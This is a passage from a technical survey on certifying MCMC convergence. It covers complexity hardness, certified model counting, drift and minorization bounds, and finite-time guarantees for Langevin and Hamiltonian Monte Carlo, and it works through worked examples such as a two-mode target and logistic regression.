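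With that limit and a given starting state, the problem is *SZK-hard*. SZK (statistical zero knowledge) is a class of problems that includes deciding whether two programs that output random strings have output distributions that are nearly the same or far apart. No fast general method for this is known. The proof uses a chain that draws its first string from one program but in the long run draws equally from both. After one step, the chain's distance from its target distribution is half the distance between the two programs' distributions.

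With the same limit but any starting state allowed, the problem is *coNP-hard*, or at least as hard as confirming that a logical formula has no solution. This is because a chain can be built that moves through the possible true/false assignments, changing one variable at a time, but tends to stay at any solution it reaches. With 100 variables, such a chain could mix in a few hundred steps if the formula had no solution, but a chain started at a solution would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving at each step. Certifying that the chain mixes quickly from every start would therefore mean confirming that none of the 2^100 assignments is a solution.

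Without the limit on mixing time, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. This holds even if c is exponentially large.

All three proofs use chains designed to encode difficult problems, and chains from ordinary statistical models may be much easier to test. The results also don't rule out a test that sometimes answers "don't know", or a proof about one particular chain.

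### Estimating the mixing time from one path

Hsu and colleagues show that a single run can produce a valid bound if the chain is reversible and has a finite, known list of states. Their procedure estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often the chain moves from each state to each other state. The precision of these estimates depends on how often the chain visits each state, however slowly it mixes. The procedure then calculates the spectral gap of the estimated chain and how far sampling error could have shifted it. This gives an interval that contains the true gap with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, however long the run. The gap and the smallest state probability together bound the mixing time.

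This comes close to what a certificate requires, because the interval is computable and holds for a finite run of the actual chain. The interval also accounts for hidden regions, since it stays uninformative until the chain has visited every state on the list. The drawback is that estimating the spectral gap γ to within a constant factor takes about 1/(γπ) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where π is the probability of the rarest state.

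Some dependence on the rarest state is unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues compare two chains with two states each. Both leave the common state with the same probability, say 0.01, but they behave differently in the rare one. Starting from the common state, either chain has at least a 75 per cent chance of staying there for 25 steps. Until it leaves, we can't tell which chain we are observing, even though one has a gap of 1 and the other a gap of 0.51.

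For the factory with 100 machines, the rarest of the 1.3 × 10^30 joint states has a probability of at most 8 × 10^-31. Even if the gap were as large as 0.01, the run would need about 10^32 steps. At a billion steps a second, this would take a hundred times as long as summing the terms of the normalising constant, which was already infeasible.

The two-mode example shows that a chain with few states can also need a very long run. Suppose we divide the range from −3 to 23 into 26 cells of width 1, and the chain proposes moves to neighbouring cells. The rarest cell, between 10 and 11, has a probability of about 10^-21, and the gap is at most about 6 × 10^-20, so the run would need more than 10^40 steps. Adding up the weights of the 26 cells would give the exact answer almost immediately.

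### Counting solutions with a logic solver

For some discrete problems, a program can rule out hidden solutions by logical proof, without visiting every state. In the coin-and-bell network, the posterior is the number of coin outcomes in which the bell rings and the switch is heads, divided by the number in which the bell rings. Other discrete models also reduce to counting if fair coins can generate their probabilities.

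ApproxMC, a widely studied program, estimates such counts by adding random parity constraints to a formula. Each constraint requires an even (or odd) number of variables in a random subset to be true, which removes about half the solutions. If a formula has a million solutions, 14 constraints leave about 61. A logic solver lists these and proves that there are no others. If it finds 60, the estimate is 60 × 2^14, or 983,040. ApproxMC repeats this several times and takes the median, which is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ.

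*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes this guarantee checkable. The guarantee is proved once in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. For each run, ApproxMC then produces a certificate, and a separate verified checker confirms the crucial claims that no more solutions exist. At δ = 0.2, this takes only nine such checks. The user still has to trust the source of random bits.

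Tan and colleagues tested the system on 1,896 problems, with limits of 5,000 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory. The ordinary counter solved 1,211 of them, and the version that writes certificates solved 1,202. The checker fully verified 1,018 of those 1,202 and ran out of time or memory on the rest. On average, it took 4.6 times as long as the counter. The project also exposed a slight bias in the random bits, minor flaws in the published analysis, and a bug in the underlying solver that the solver's standard random testing had been unable to find.

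The tests used ε = 0.8, so each count could be off by a factor of 1.8 and a ratio of two counts by a factor of 3.24. This is loose, but it can be enough for a decision. If the estimated probability of harm is 1 per cent and both counts are within their limits, the true probability is at least 0.3 per cent, well above a limit of one in a thousand. Reducing the chance of failure takes only a few more repetitions. Greater precision takes more computation, because at ε = 0.1 the solver may have to list about 1,300 solutions each time instead of 72.

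Exact counts can have certificates too. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) converts a formula into a structure from which a program can easily calculate weighted counts, and uses a checker verified in the proof assistant Lean to confirm that the structure is equivalent to the formula. Weighted counts can represent unequal probabilities directly. *count-catcher* (2026) turns a counting certificate into a Lean theorem that states the exact number of solutions without listing them.

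The hardness results apply to all of these tools. ApproxMC failed to count 685 of the 1,896 problems within the limits. But when a certified counter fails, it runs out of time or memory and the user gets no certificate, whereas a Markov chain stuck in one mode still returns an answer that looks normal.

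## Why are proved bounds on mixing times usually too loose to use?

The hardness results in the last section apply to tests that must work on every chain. A mathematician can study one chain and prove, before anyone runs it, how many steps are enough. Such a proof is a certificate, and statisticians have had a general method for constructing one since the 1990s. But the proved number of steps is often thousands or millions of times larger than the number the chain needs, and the gap tends to widen as the number of dimensions grows.

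### Drift and minorization

The recipe uses two copies of the chain. One starts at the user's starting point x. The other starts at a random draw from the posterior, so it has the posterior distribution at every step. If the copies meet, they move together from then on. The total variation distance between the first copy's distribution and the posterior after m steps is therefore at most the probability that the copies haven't met by then. This argument is called *coupling*. The copies here are used only in the proof, although a sampler can also run coupled chains.

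Two conditions make it possible to bound that probability:

- The *drift condition* uses a function V, never negative, that measures how far a point is from the centre. From any point x, the average value of V after one step is at most λV(x) + L, where λ is below 1. When V is large, this pulls the chain inwards.
- The *minorization condition* concerns a central region C, called the small set, which contains the points where V is at most d. The number d must exceed 2L/(1 − λ). From every point in C, the next state has a probability of at least 1 − γ of being a draw from one fixed distribution, the same for all of C.

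When both copies are in C, they can share that draw and land on the same point. The drift condition ensures that they are both in C often enough.

Qin and Hobert (2019), in *Wasserstein-based methods for convergence complexity analysis of MCMC with applications*, state the bound that Rosenthal derived from these conditions in 1995. After m steps from x, the total variation distance is at most

γ^(am) + (1 + L/(1 − λ) + V(x)) × (A^(1−a) × B^a)^m,

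where A = (1 + 2L + λd)/(1 + d), B = 1 + 2(λd + L), and a is any number between 0 and 1. The first term allows for the copies having at least am chances to meet and missing every one. The second allows for their having fewer chances than that. The user picks a to balance the two.

### A chain that needs seven steps

In the Gaussian autoregressive chain, the next state is half the current state plus normal noise with variance 3/4 in each coordinate. Its long-run distribution is the standard normal, and its true convergence rate is 1/2 regardless of the number of dimensions, so each step eventually halves the error.

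Let V(x) be c times the squared distance of x from the origin. Then λ is 1/4 and L is 3cp/4 in p dimensions. The table uses Rosenthal's bound with c and the radius of C set close to their best values. The chain starts √p from the origin, a typical distance, and the goal is a total variation distance of 0.01.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale c | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| Radius of C | 2.1 | 4.8 |
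| Chance of meeting, 1 − γ | 0.225 | 0.000021 |
| Proved rate per step | 0.948 | 0.9999984 |
| Steps according to the bound | 104 | about 3.3 million |
| Steps actually needed | 6 | 7 |

In one dimension the bound is loose but harmless, because a computer can run 104 steps in almost no time. *Renewal theory and computable convergence rates for geometrically ergodic Markov chains* (Baxendale, 2005) gets a similar rate of 0.946 from coupling, and improves it to 0.897 with its own method, which follows the returns of a single chain to C.

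In ten dimensions, the bound is loose because of the minorization condition. Qin and Hobert show that the drift condition means C must hold at least half of the posterior's probability, and any set that large contains points about 6 units apart. From two such points, the chain's next positions follow bell curves with centres 3 units apart and a standard deviation of only 0.87 in each direction, so the curves barely overlap. The minorization condition requires an overlap shared by the curves from every point in C, which is smaller still.

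### Could a cleverer proof do better?

Qin and Hobert (2020), in *On the limitations of single-step drift and minorization*, asked whether the bounds are loose because of the choice of V and C or because of the method itself. They considered every bound that depends only on the constants in the drift and minorization conditions, such as λ and γ. Such a bound has to hold for every chain with the same constants, so it can't be better than the convergence rate of the slowest one.

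A chain can satisfy Baxendale's version of the conditions and still converge almost as slowly as Baxendale's formula allows. One chain built to show this has states numbered from 0 to α. From state 1, it moves to 0 with probability ε and stays there forever. Otherwise it jumps to α and moves back one state at a time until it reaches 1 again. Baxendale's formula is therefore close to the best bound that anyone could derive from the numbers in those conditions.

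For the autoregressive chain in ten dimensions, Qin and Hobert tuned the conditions and got a proved rate of 0.99993 from Baxendale's formula, which means about 66,000 steps to shrink the error a hundredfold. They then proved that no choice of V and C could bring the proved rate below 0.922. Even that rate would mean 57 steps, while the true rate of 1/2 means 7. As the dimension grows, the best possible proved rate approaches 1 while the true rate stays the same. For Rosenthal's conditions in 100 dimensions, their formula implies that even an ideal bound would require more than 500 million steps.

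Qin and Hobert found that bounds based on single-step conditions are also too loose for the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which proposes a move along the gradient of the log density plus some noise, then accepts or rejects it. For targets with independent, identically distributed coordinates and a smooth log density, and step sizes that shrink as a power of the dimension, the number of steps that these conditions can prove sufficient grows faster than any power of the dimension. Qin and Hobert conjectured that the true number grows only polynomially for strongly log-concave targets, but single-step conditions could never prove this.

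These limits apply to conditions on a single step, and even then not to every chain. On a star-shaped graph, where every outer point connects only to the centre, Rosenthal's conditions can give the exact rate however many points there are. On a loop with an odd number of points (at least five), the conditions can't hold at all, even though a random walk on the loop converges.

### Proofs that gave a run length

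Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Convergence Rates of Attractive-Repulsive MCMC Algorithms*, proved a usable bound for a small physics model of three particles in a square, which repel one another and are drawn towards a corner. The whole space can serve as the small set, and two copies of the chain have a 2.8 per cent chance of meeting at each step, so the distance from the target distribution after n steps is at most 0.972^n. This bound falls below 0.01 after 163 steps. R-hat and direct simulation suggested that about 30 were enough, but the additional steps take so little extra computation that a user may as well run all 163.

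Their second model has one particle moving in an unbounded plane. For any given region, the expected fraction of the first n steps that the chain spends there provably differs from the region's true probability by at most 39,900,000/n. Reducing this bound to 0.01 would take about four billion steps, while simulations suggested that the chain had roughly converged after 300.

*Complexity Results for MCMC Derived from Quantitative Bounds* (Yang and Rosenthal, 2017) studies a Bayesian posterior, unlike the two targets above. In the model, each of n measurements has its own unknown mean, and the means come from a bell curve whose centre and variance are also unknown. The sampler updates each group of unknowns in turn, given the others. A drift and minorization proof from 1996 gives a bound on the number of steps that grows exponentially with n.

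Yang and Rosenthal traced the difficulty to states where the unknown variance is close to zero and the pull towards the centre is weak. They required the drift condition only on a "large set" that excludes those states, and added a term to the bound for the chance of visiting them. For a suitable starting point and fairly ordinary data, they proved that the number of steps needed to mix stays below a constant however large n becomes.

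That is a big improvement in theory, but a user can't use it to decide when to stop the chain. Yang and Rosenthal didn't compute the constants, one of which depends on an unknown feature of the data. With n measurements, the bound also includes a term proportional to k/√n after k steps, which grows as the chain runs. If that term's constant were 1, then with 10,000 measurements the bound would be above 0.1 at every step after the tenth.

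### Looking several steps ahead, or measuring distance

The minorization condition is much easier to satisfy over several steps than over one. For the autoregressive chain in ten dimensions, the chance of meeting from the small set in the table rises from about 1 in 48,000 after one step to 63 per cent after five. This calculation is possible because the chain's distribution after five steps has a simple formula, but Qin and Hobert point out that samplers used in practice rarely have such a formula.

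Another fix is to prove that the copies get closer instead of waiting for them to coincide. If both copies of the autoregressive chain receive the same noise, the distance between them halves at every step. In ten dimensions the average distance starts at 4.5 or less, so after seven steps it is at most 0.035. On the eighth step, the copies can receive different noise, chosen to make them as likely as possible to coincide. The probability that they don't is at most 0.008. This proves that eight steps are enough, which is one more than the chain needs.

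Madras and Sezer developed this way of turning a Wasserstein bound into a total variation bound, and Qin and Hobert applied it to real Bayesian models, including probit regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes from measured variables. When the prior shrinks the coefficients strongly enough, the sampler's convergence rate stays below a fixed number less than 1, however many observations and variables there are. Qin and Hobert's earlier drift and minorization analysis could handle growth in the number of observations or the number of variables, but not both. But the new result describes how the rate behaves as the problem grows, so a user with one data set would still have to work out the constants.

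If a chain mixes slowly, any correct bound on its mixing time must be large. In the two-mode example, a chain that starts near zero quickly gets within 0.01 of the target, but any correct bound on the time to get within 0.005 must exceed 10^20 steps. So a user can't tell from the size of an enormous bound whether the proof is loose or the chain is slow.

### Can a machine find the conditions?

Finding a good V by hand takes ingenuity. In *Deep Learning for Computing Convergence Rates of Markov Chains*, Qu, Blanchet and Glynn (2024) trained neural networks to do it. They used *contractive drift*, a condition they had introduced in *Computable Bounds on Convergence of Markov Chains in Wasserstein Distance* (2023), which combines the pull towards the centre with the tendency of nearby copies to approach each other. A step from x stretches or shrinks small distances by some factor. For every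 x, the average of this factor times V at the next state must be at most V(x) − U(x), where U is a positive function chosen in advance. The Wasserstein distance after n steps is then at most C × r^n, where r = 1 − (smallest value of U)/(largest value of V).

The neural network learns a V for which the two sides are nearly equal. In one example, the chain was a method for fitting a two-parameter model by small random corrections. Training took under ten minutes on a laptop and gave a bound of 8.1 × (1 − 0.00107)^n, which falls below 0.01 after about 6,300 steps. A short argument by hand already gives 0.001 in place of 0.00107, so the neural network added little here. For a network of two fluid tanks, where convergence comes mostly from drift, the bound was 5.67 × (1 − 0.017)^n.

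These numbers are estimates because the inequality has to hold at every point, but the program checks it only at randomly chosen points and uses simulated steps to estimate the average at each one. Qu and colleagues prove that with enough points and simulations, the inequality holds everywhere, up to a chosen tolerance, with a chosen probability. A user who worked out the constants and met those requirements would have a certificate. But the number of points required grows exponentially with the dimension. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10^20 in ten. In their examples, Qu and colleagues used the sampled values directly, without subtracting a tolerance.

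*Deep Learning for Markov Chains* (Qu, Blanchet and Glynn, 2025) extends the approach to related equations and unbounded spaces. Its guarantee bounds the network's mean squared error, which can be small even if the inequality fails badly in a small region. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the dimension grows. For a solution with one degree of smoothness in ten dimensions, cutting the error bound tenfold takes about a million times as many samples.

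To turn a trained V into a proof, a person or an AI system would also have to show that the inequality holds between the checked points, for instance by bounding how fast each side can change. A proof assistant could then check the argument. Automation would not remove the limits on single-step drift and minorization, because those hold for every V and C.

Hu (2026), in *Self-Certifying Transport MCMC via Dual Spectral-Gap Certificates*, tries to make the sampler certify itself. A neural network called a normalising flow reshapes a bell curve to resemble the posterior, and its draws serve as Metropolis-Hastings proposals. If the log importance weight varies by at most C, Hu bounds the spectral gap below by 2/(1 + e^C). This bound can exceed the true gap. Suppose a proposal picks state A 99 per cent of the time and state B otherwise, and B's weight is e times A's, so that C is 1. The chain's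 gap is 0.374, but the formula gives a lower bound of 0.538. The value e^−C, here 0.368, would be a valid lower bound.

Bounding C is harder. One of Hu's certificates covers a ball that holds most of the proposal's probability, but it becomes very weak from about six dimensions. It also needs a proved limit on the gradient, and the experiments use the largest gradient observed instead. The other excludes points with unusually high or low weights. It still gives informative values in 20 dimensions, but it applies only to a chain confined to the remaining core. Hu proves how much of the proposal's probability this core holds, but not how much of the posterior's.

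In the two-mode example with N(0,1) as the proposal, the weight is constant to dozens of decimal places across any ball of radius 4. Both certificates would indicate a nearly perfect sampler, because neither covers the region around 20. Hu also estimates the core's share of the posterior, but uses draws from the same proposal, so this estimate would miss the second mode too.

For some models, we can bound the answer without analysing how fast any chain converges. One example is *spin systems*, models from physics in which many simple variables influence their neighbours. *Convergence of linear programming hierarchies for Gibbs states of spin systems* (2025) uses a series of linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to compute certified upper and lower bounds on averages that involve only a few of the variables. These bounds are valid even if nobody has analysed how quickly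 they tighten, so a user can stop as soon as the upper and lower bounds are close enough for the decision at hand.

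## When do Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo have finite-time guarantees?

Some convergence proofs rely on the shape of the target distribution instead of starting from a particular chain, as drift and minorization proofs do. If the log density curves downwards everywhere at a known minimum rate, theorems give a sufficient number of steps that the user can calculate before the run. For a small logistic regression, that number is about 11,000, which is low enough for the bound to be a usable certificate. Most machine learning models don't have targets of this shape, and for them the theorems either don't apply or depend on unknown constants.

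### Three algorithms that follow the gradient

Write the target density as proportional to e^(−f), so that f is minus the logarithm of prior times likelihood. The *unadjusted Langevin algorithm* repeats one update:

new θ = θ − h∇f(θ) + √(2h) ξ

Here ∇f is the gradient of f, h is the step size, and ξ is a vector of independent standard normal draws. The gradient term moves the point towards higher density, and the noise keeps it from settling at the peak. The algorithm accepts every move, so its long-run distribution is slightly wrong. For a standard normal target, the long-run variance is 1/(1 − h/2), which is about 1.05 when h is 0.1.

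The *Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (MALA) uses the same update as a proposal and then accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. This removes the long-run error.

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) gives the point a momentum, so that it travels a long way before changing direction. Bou-Rabee (2026), in *Breaking Resonance*, studies a version with random travel times:

1. Draw a momentum v from the standard normal distribution, and draw a travel time.
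2. Follow the motion in small steps. Each step changes v by −(h/2)∇f(θ), moves θ by hv, and then changes v by −(h/2)∇f at the new θ.
3. Compute the energy f(θ) + |v|²/2 at the start and end of the path. Accept the end point with probability min{1, e^(start energy − end energy)}. Otherwise stay at the starting point.

Exact motion would conserve energy and never lead to a rejection, so step 3 only corrects the error from moving in finite steps. The travel time is random because with a fixed one the chain may never converge to the target. For example, with a standard normal target, exact motion for a time π takes θ to −θ whatever the momentum, so a chain started at 3 would alternate between 3 and −3 forever.

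### A bound that gives a number of steps

The bounds depend on two constants. A density is *strongly log-concave* with constant m if the second derivative of f, the negative log of the density, is at least m at every point and in every direction. Such a density is also *smooth* with constant L if that second derivative never exceeds L. The ratio κ = L/m is the *condition number*. For a bell curve in several dimensions, the widest standard deviation is 1/√m and the narrowest is 1/√L. A large κ makes sampling slow because the steps must be short enough for the narrow direction, so the chain needs many of them to cross the wide one.

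Dalalyan and Karagulyan (2017), in *User-friendly guarantees for the Langevin Monte Carlo with inaccurate gradient*, bound the error of the unadjusted algorithm in W₂, the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances. If h is at most 2/(m + L), then after K steps in d dimensions

W₂(after K steps) ≤ (1 − mh)^K × W₂(start) + 1.65 (L/m) √(hd).

The proof compares the chain with an ideal process that follows the gradient continuously. This process starts with the target distribution and keeps it. If both receive the same noise, two things happen during each step:

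- The gradient pulls the two points together, shrinking the distance between them by a factor of at least 1 − mh.
- The chain uses the gradient from the start of the step, while the ideal process keeps updating its own. The noise moves the ideal process by about √(2hd) during the step, which can change its gradient by about L√(2hd). This adds at most 1.65 L√d × h^(3/2) to the distance.

Each of these errors shrinks by a factor of 1 − mh at every later step, so over all the steps they add up to at most 1.65 L√d × h^(3/2)/(mh), the last term of the bound. The constant 1.65 is 7√2/6 rounded up.

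Suppose m = 1, L = 10 and d = 10, and the user wants a W₂ error of at most 0.1. A chain that starts at the peak has an initial error of at most √(d/m), or 3.16. If each term of the bound may contribute 0.05, the step size h can be at most 9.2 × 10^-7, and K is about 4.5 million steps. A better split of the 0.1 between the terms reduces K to about 1.9 million.

The same two researchers have since proved a much better bound for the same algorithm. In *Improved Guarantees for Langevin Monte Carlo with Average Smoothness* (Dalalyan and Karagulyan, 2026), the squared error after K steps is at most

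e^(−2mKh) × W₂(start)² + (A + m)hd/(2m),

provided that h is at most 1/L. Here A is the average, over the coordinates, of the largest second derivative along each one. It can replace L because the noise spreads evenly over all directions instead of concentrating on the most curved one. Even if A is as large as L, the worked case now needs only about 29,000 steps. With step sizes that shrink during the run, it needs about 11,000.

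Some targets of this kind need far fewer steps. One example is a ten-dimensional Gaussian with curvature 10 in nine directions and 1 in the tenth. The chain's distribution then has an exact formula at every step, and 34 steps of size 0.031, starting from the peak, bring the error below 0.1. For this target, the 2017 bound is more than 50,000 times too large even with the better division, and the best 2026 figure is about 320 times too large. Part of the remaining gap may be unavoidable, because the bound has to hold for every target with the same constants.

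### A posterior that qualifies

*Logistic regression* predicts a yes-or-no outcome from measured features. If each coefficient has a standard normal prior, the prior adds exactly 1 to the second derivative of f in every direction. An observation with features x and predicted probability q adds q(1 − q) times the square of x's component in that direction. Since q(1 − q) is always between 0 and 1/4, m is 1 and L is 1 plus a quarter of the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, where X is the table of features.

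In the worked case, there are 36 observations of ten uncorrelated features, each coded as +1 or −1, so that eigenvalue is 36 and L is 10. The user doesn't have to find the peak, because Dalalyan and Karagulyan's 2017 paper shows that when f is never negative, the squared starting error is at most (2f(θ) + d)/m, where θ is the starting point. With all coefficients starting at zero, f is 36 × log 2, or about 25, and the squared error is at most 60. The shrinking-step bound then requires 11,002 steps.

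This meets all four requirements for a certified bound. The guarantee covers the distribution of the last point of a run, so estimating an average takes many separate runs. A thousand runs would take 11 million gradient evaluations, which a laptop can easily handle. The expected value of the mean of their end points is within 0.1 of the true posterior mean, and the user can bound the sampling error separately.

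The bound gets worse with more data. With 3,600 observations, L rises to 901 but the proved m is still 1, because the observations add almost no curvature at points where q is close to 0 or 1. If the true coefficients are small, the posterior is also about ten times narrower, so the user would want an error of 0.01. The bound then requires about 90 million steps per run. Correlated features can raise L further, but Dalalyan and Karagulyan show that A may stay the same. In that case, the 2026 bound can be better than older ones by a factor of about d.

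Many other models fail the test:

- In the two-mode example, the second derivative of f falls to −99 between the modes, so no positive m exists.
- In a neural network, swapping two hidden units leaves the predictions unchanged, so the posterior usually has several separate copies of each peak. A two-layer network does qualify if its first layer is fixed, the loss is convex and the prior on the other weights is normal.
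- Probabilistic programs often contain discrete choices or branches that make the density jump, so f may have no gradient at some points.

If a mixture's components and weights are known, the user can draw a component and then run the chain on that component alone. Dalalyan and Karagulyan prove that their guarantee also holds for this procedure, but in the two-mode example the user would have to know about the mode at 20.

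### Warm starts

Proofs for MALA and HMC often assume a *warm start*, a starting distribution whose density is nowhere much higher than the target's. From a *cold start*, such as a single fixed point, both methods need smaller steps to avoid rejecting almost every proposal. *Algorithmic warm starts for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2026) reports that MALA's mixing time grows with the dimension d like √d from a warm start but like d from a cold one. The paper proposes running HMC without the accept/reject test until the chain is warm, then turning the test on.

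A user who knows L and the location of the peak can start from a bell curve centred there with variance 1/L in each direction. Its density is at most κ^(d/2) times the target's. This bound is 100,000 in the worked case and 10^500 if d is 1,000. The number of HMC trajectories in Bou-Rabee's theorem grows with the logarithm of the bound. For a total variation distance of 0.01, the theorem requires about three times as many trajectories as it would from a perfect start if d is 10, and more than 200 times as many if d is 1,000.

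Oberdörster (2026), in *High-probability Uniform Mixing via Dobrushin Contraction and Accelerated Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, proves fast mixing from fixed starting points too, as long as they lie in a region that holds nearly all of the target's probability. The theorem proves that this region exists but doesn't identify it, so a user cannot tell from the theorem alone whether a particular starting point is in it.

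A warm start does not ensure that a chain will find a missing mode in a reasonable time. In the two-mode example, N(0,1) is an extremely warm start because its density is never more than 1.02 times the target's. A chain started from it would still take more than 10^20 steps to find most of the missing 1 per cent of the target's probability mass.

### The best current rates

Oberdörster explains that momentum helps because HMC moves in a consistent direction, while MALA moves like a random walk, which covers a distance proportional to the square root of the time. To cross the widest direction, of length 1/√m, MALA therefore needs time 1/m and HMC only 1/√m. Both need steps of about 1/(√L × d^(1/4)) to keep the energy error small, so MALA takes about κ√d steps and HMC about √κ × d^(1/4). With κ = 100 and d = 10,000, MALA takes about 10,000 steps and HMC about 100.

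Researchers proved most of this advantage only in 2026. *Persistence Pays* (2026) proved growth with √κ for a close relative of HMC that refreshes its momentum gradually, and Bou-Rabee proved it for HMC with random travel times. Oberdörster proved both √κ and d^(1/4) growth for the gradual version. *Accelerated High-Accuracy Sampling from a Warm Start* (2026) proved the same rate for a different sampler. Yuan, Guo and Chen (2026) also proved it in *Reflected Proximal Dynamics for Accelerated High-Accuracy Log-Concave Sampling*, and they included the computation needed to find a warm start.

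The table gives the number of gradient evaluations for strongly log-concave targets, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. H measures how fast the second derivatives of f can change, and Oberdörster uses a stricter measure than Bou-Rabee. ε is the W₂ error divided by √(d/m) for the unadjusted algorithm and the total variation distance for the others.

| Method | Enough | Growth with accuracy | Proved minimum |
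|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted Langevin (Dalalyan and Karagulyan) | κ + A/(mε²) | 1/ε² | – |
| MALA, warm start (*Accelerated High-Accuracy Sampling from a Warm Start*) | κ√d | powers of log(1/ε) | √d; d from a cold start |
| HMC, warm start (Bou-Rabee) | √(κd) + √H (d/m)^(3/4) | powers of log(1/ε) | √κ; κ^(2/3) if H is unlimited and h is fixed in advance |
| HMC with gradual refreshment (Oberdörster) | (√κ + √H/m^(3/4)) d^(1/4) | powers of log(1/ε) | – |
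| Best of any method, warm start (Yuan and colleagues) | √κ × d^(1/4) | powers of log(1/ε) | √κ or d, whichever is smaller |
| The same, including the cost of the warm start | κ^(6/7) × d^(1/4) | powers of log(1/ε) | as above |

The minimum in the last two rows comes from Gaussian targets and appears in Zhou and Suzuki's survey of known bounds. Their own lower bound on growth with dimension also applies to these rows.

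These rates show which algorithm is faster on large problems, but a user also needs the constants to decide when to stop, and those can be restrictive. The proof in *Persistence Pays* requires a scaled step size of at most 0.002. Bou-Rabee's proof has an advantage for certification because the proof assistant Lean has checked it, including its explicit constants, with two earlier results taken as assumptions. The user would still have to establish m, L, H and the warmth of the start.

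### What the KLS theorem adds

Some targets are log-concave but not strongly log-concave. *Exploiting Exact Conditionals Improves Conditioning* (2026) gives the example of independent variables with logistic distributions. Their log density becomes almost linear far from the centre, so m is zero and the bounds above give no guarantee.

In 1995, while studying a random walk that samples from convex shapes, Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits (KLS) made a conjecture about bottlenecks in such targets. A bottleneck is a thin boundary separating two large shares of the probability. The KLS conjecture says that no log-concave distribution has a bottleneck much worse than its worst flat one, however many dimensions there are.

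In *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) prove the conjecture and credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and ideas. Their theorem bounds the *Poincaré constant*, the smallest number P for which the variance of every function g is at most P times the average of |∇g|². P is at most C times the target's largest variance in any direction, with the same C for all log-concave distributions in all dimensions. The continuous Langevin process converges to the target from a warm start at a rate of 1/P.

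The time this process needs from a warm start therefore depends mainly on the target's widest direction. A certificate would need a value for C, which the theorem doesn't give, and an upper bound on the largest variance, which is one of the things users run the sampler to learn. An older result with an explicit constant shows that P is at most the squared diameter divided by π² for a uniform distribution on a convex shape. For a 100-dimensional cube with unit variance along each axis, this bound is 122, while the true value of P is 1.2.

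### Log-Sobolev constants

Some targets with several modes satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality. A target satisfies it with constant α if, for every distribution ν, the KL divergence from ν to the target is at most 1/(2α) times the average, under ν, of the squared norm of the gradient of their log density ratio. The KL divergence then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2αt) under the continuous Langevin process. An m-strongly log-concave target satisfies the inequality with α = m.

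L/α replaces the condition number. Zhou and Suzuki show that the required computation must grow in proportion to L/α, which rules out the square-root reduction that momentum brings for strongly log-concave targets. The best rate they list is (L/α) × d^(1/5). *Subpolynomial-Query Proximal Sampling Beyond Log-Concavity* (2026) lowers the exponent of d to any positive number, however small.

The constant α is rarely known because it depends on the least probable passages between regions. The two-mode example satisfies the inequality, but its α is at most about 5 × 10^-21. Since L is 99, the ratio L/α is at least about 2 × 10^22. A user who had explored only the large mode would see a standard normal distribution, for which α is 1.

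If f differs from a strongly convex function by an amount that varies by at most b, then α is at least m × e^(−b), where m is the convex function's strong convexity constant. This general lower limit is often far too low. In the targets that Zhou and Suzuki built for their proof, a parameter t controls how well hidden some of the probability is. The general limit shrinks like e^(−4t²), but a long calculation specific to these targets shows that α shrinks only about as fast as e^(−t²/2). At t = 4, these factors are about 10^-28 and 3 × 10^-4.

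### When one peak is not enough

A Markov chain can get stuck even when the posterior has a single peak and its density rises all the way towards it. *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors* (Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can happen in high dimensions because the region around the peak has so little volume.

In one illustration, the prior is uniform on the surface of a sphere in n dimensions, and the log-likelihood is 1.05 n r³, where r is the correlation between a point and the true answer. The log-likelihood rises steadily as r goes from 0 to 1, but the area of the sphere at correlation r shrinks roughly like (1 − r²)^(n/2). With n = 1,000, a thin band near r = 0.77 has about 10^13 times the posterior probability of an equally thin band at r = 0, so nearly all the probability is close to the true answer. But the band at r = 0.37 has only about a billionth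 of the probability of the one at 0. A chain that starts near 0 and moves in small steps has to pass through that band, which would typically take around a billion steps or more. With n = 2,000, it would take around 10^18.

The chain doesn't climb steadily because almost every random move from a point with r above 0 leads back towards 0, and the likelihood's slope there is too weak to compensate. Strong log-concavity rules out this failure.

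Bandeira and colleagues prove a similar result for regression models with normal priors, which are common in scientific problems. For models they construct, the time to reach the region that holds almost all the probability grows exponentially with the number of observations. The theorem covers MALA with suitably small steps but not samplers that make long jumps, and it shows only that some starting points are this slow.

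Spreading out the starting points would not reveal the problem in the sphere example. Almost all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies close to r = 0, so nearly all chains started at random would begin there. They would explore the same region and produce similar samples, so they would probably pass the R-hat check even though almost all of the posterior probability lies elsewhere.

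## Can a sampler measure its own error by coupling?

The theorems in the last two sections bound a chain's error before it runs, but they need constants that users often don't know. Users can instead run two copies of the chain and record how long they take to meet. This gives exact draws from the posterior for a few models, and for many more it gives estimates with no bias from the starting point and an estimated bound on the total variation distance. But if no run visits a mode, the copies still meet quickly, and the estimated bound falls to zero.

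### Why meeting limits the error

The proof of Rosenthal's bound couples two copies of the chain. Copy X starts where the user chose, copy Y starts from a posterior draw, and they stay together once they meet. The copies share random numbers, but each one, viewed alone, follows the chain's usual rules.

For any event A, the probability that X is in A after t steps and the probability that Y is in A differ by at most the probability that the copies haven't met, because runs in which they have met add the same amount to both. This is true for every event, so the probability that the copies haven't met also bounds the error in total variation distance.

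In the alarm case, a copy at "no fault" always moves to "fault", and a copy at "fault" stays there with probability 0.4375. Two copies in different states therefore meet at the next step with probability 0.4375. If X starts at "no fault", it differs from a posterior draw with probability 0.64, so after ten steps the copies still differ with probability 0.64 × 0.5625^10, or 0.002.

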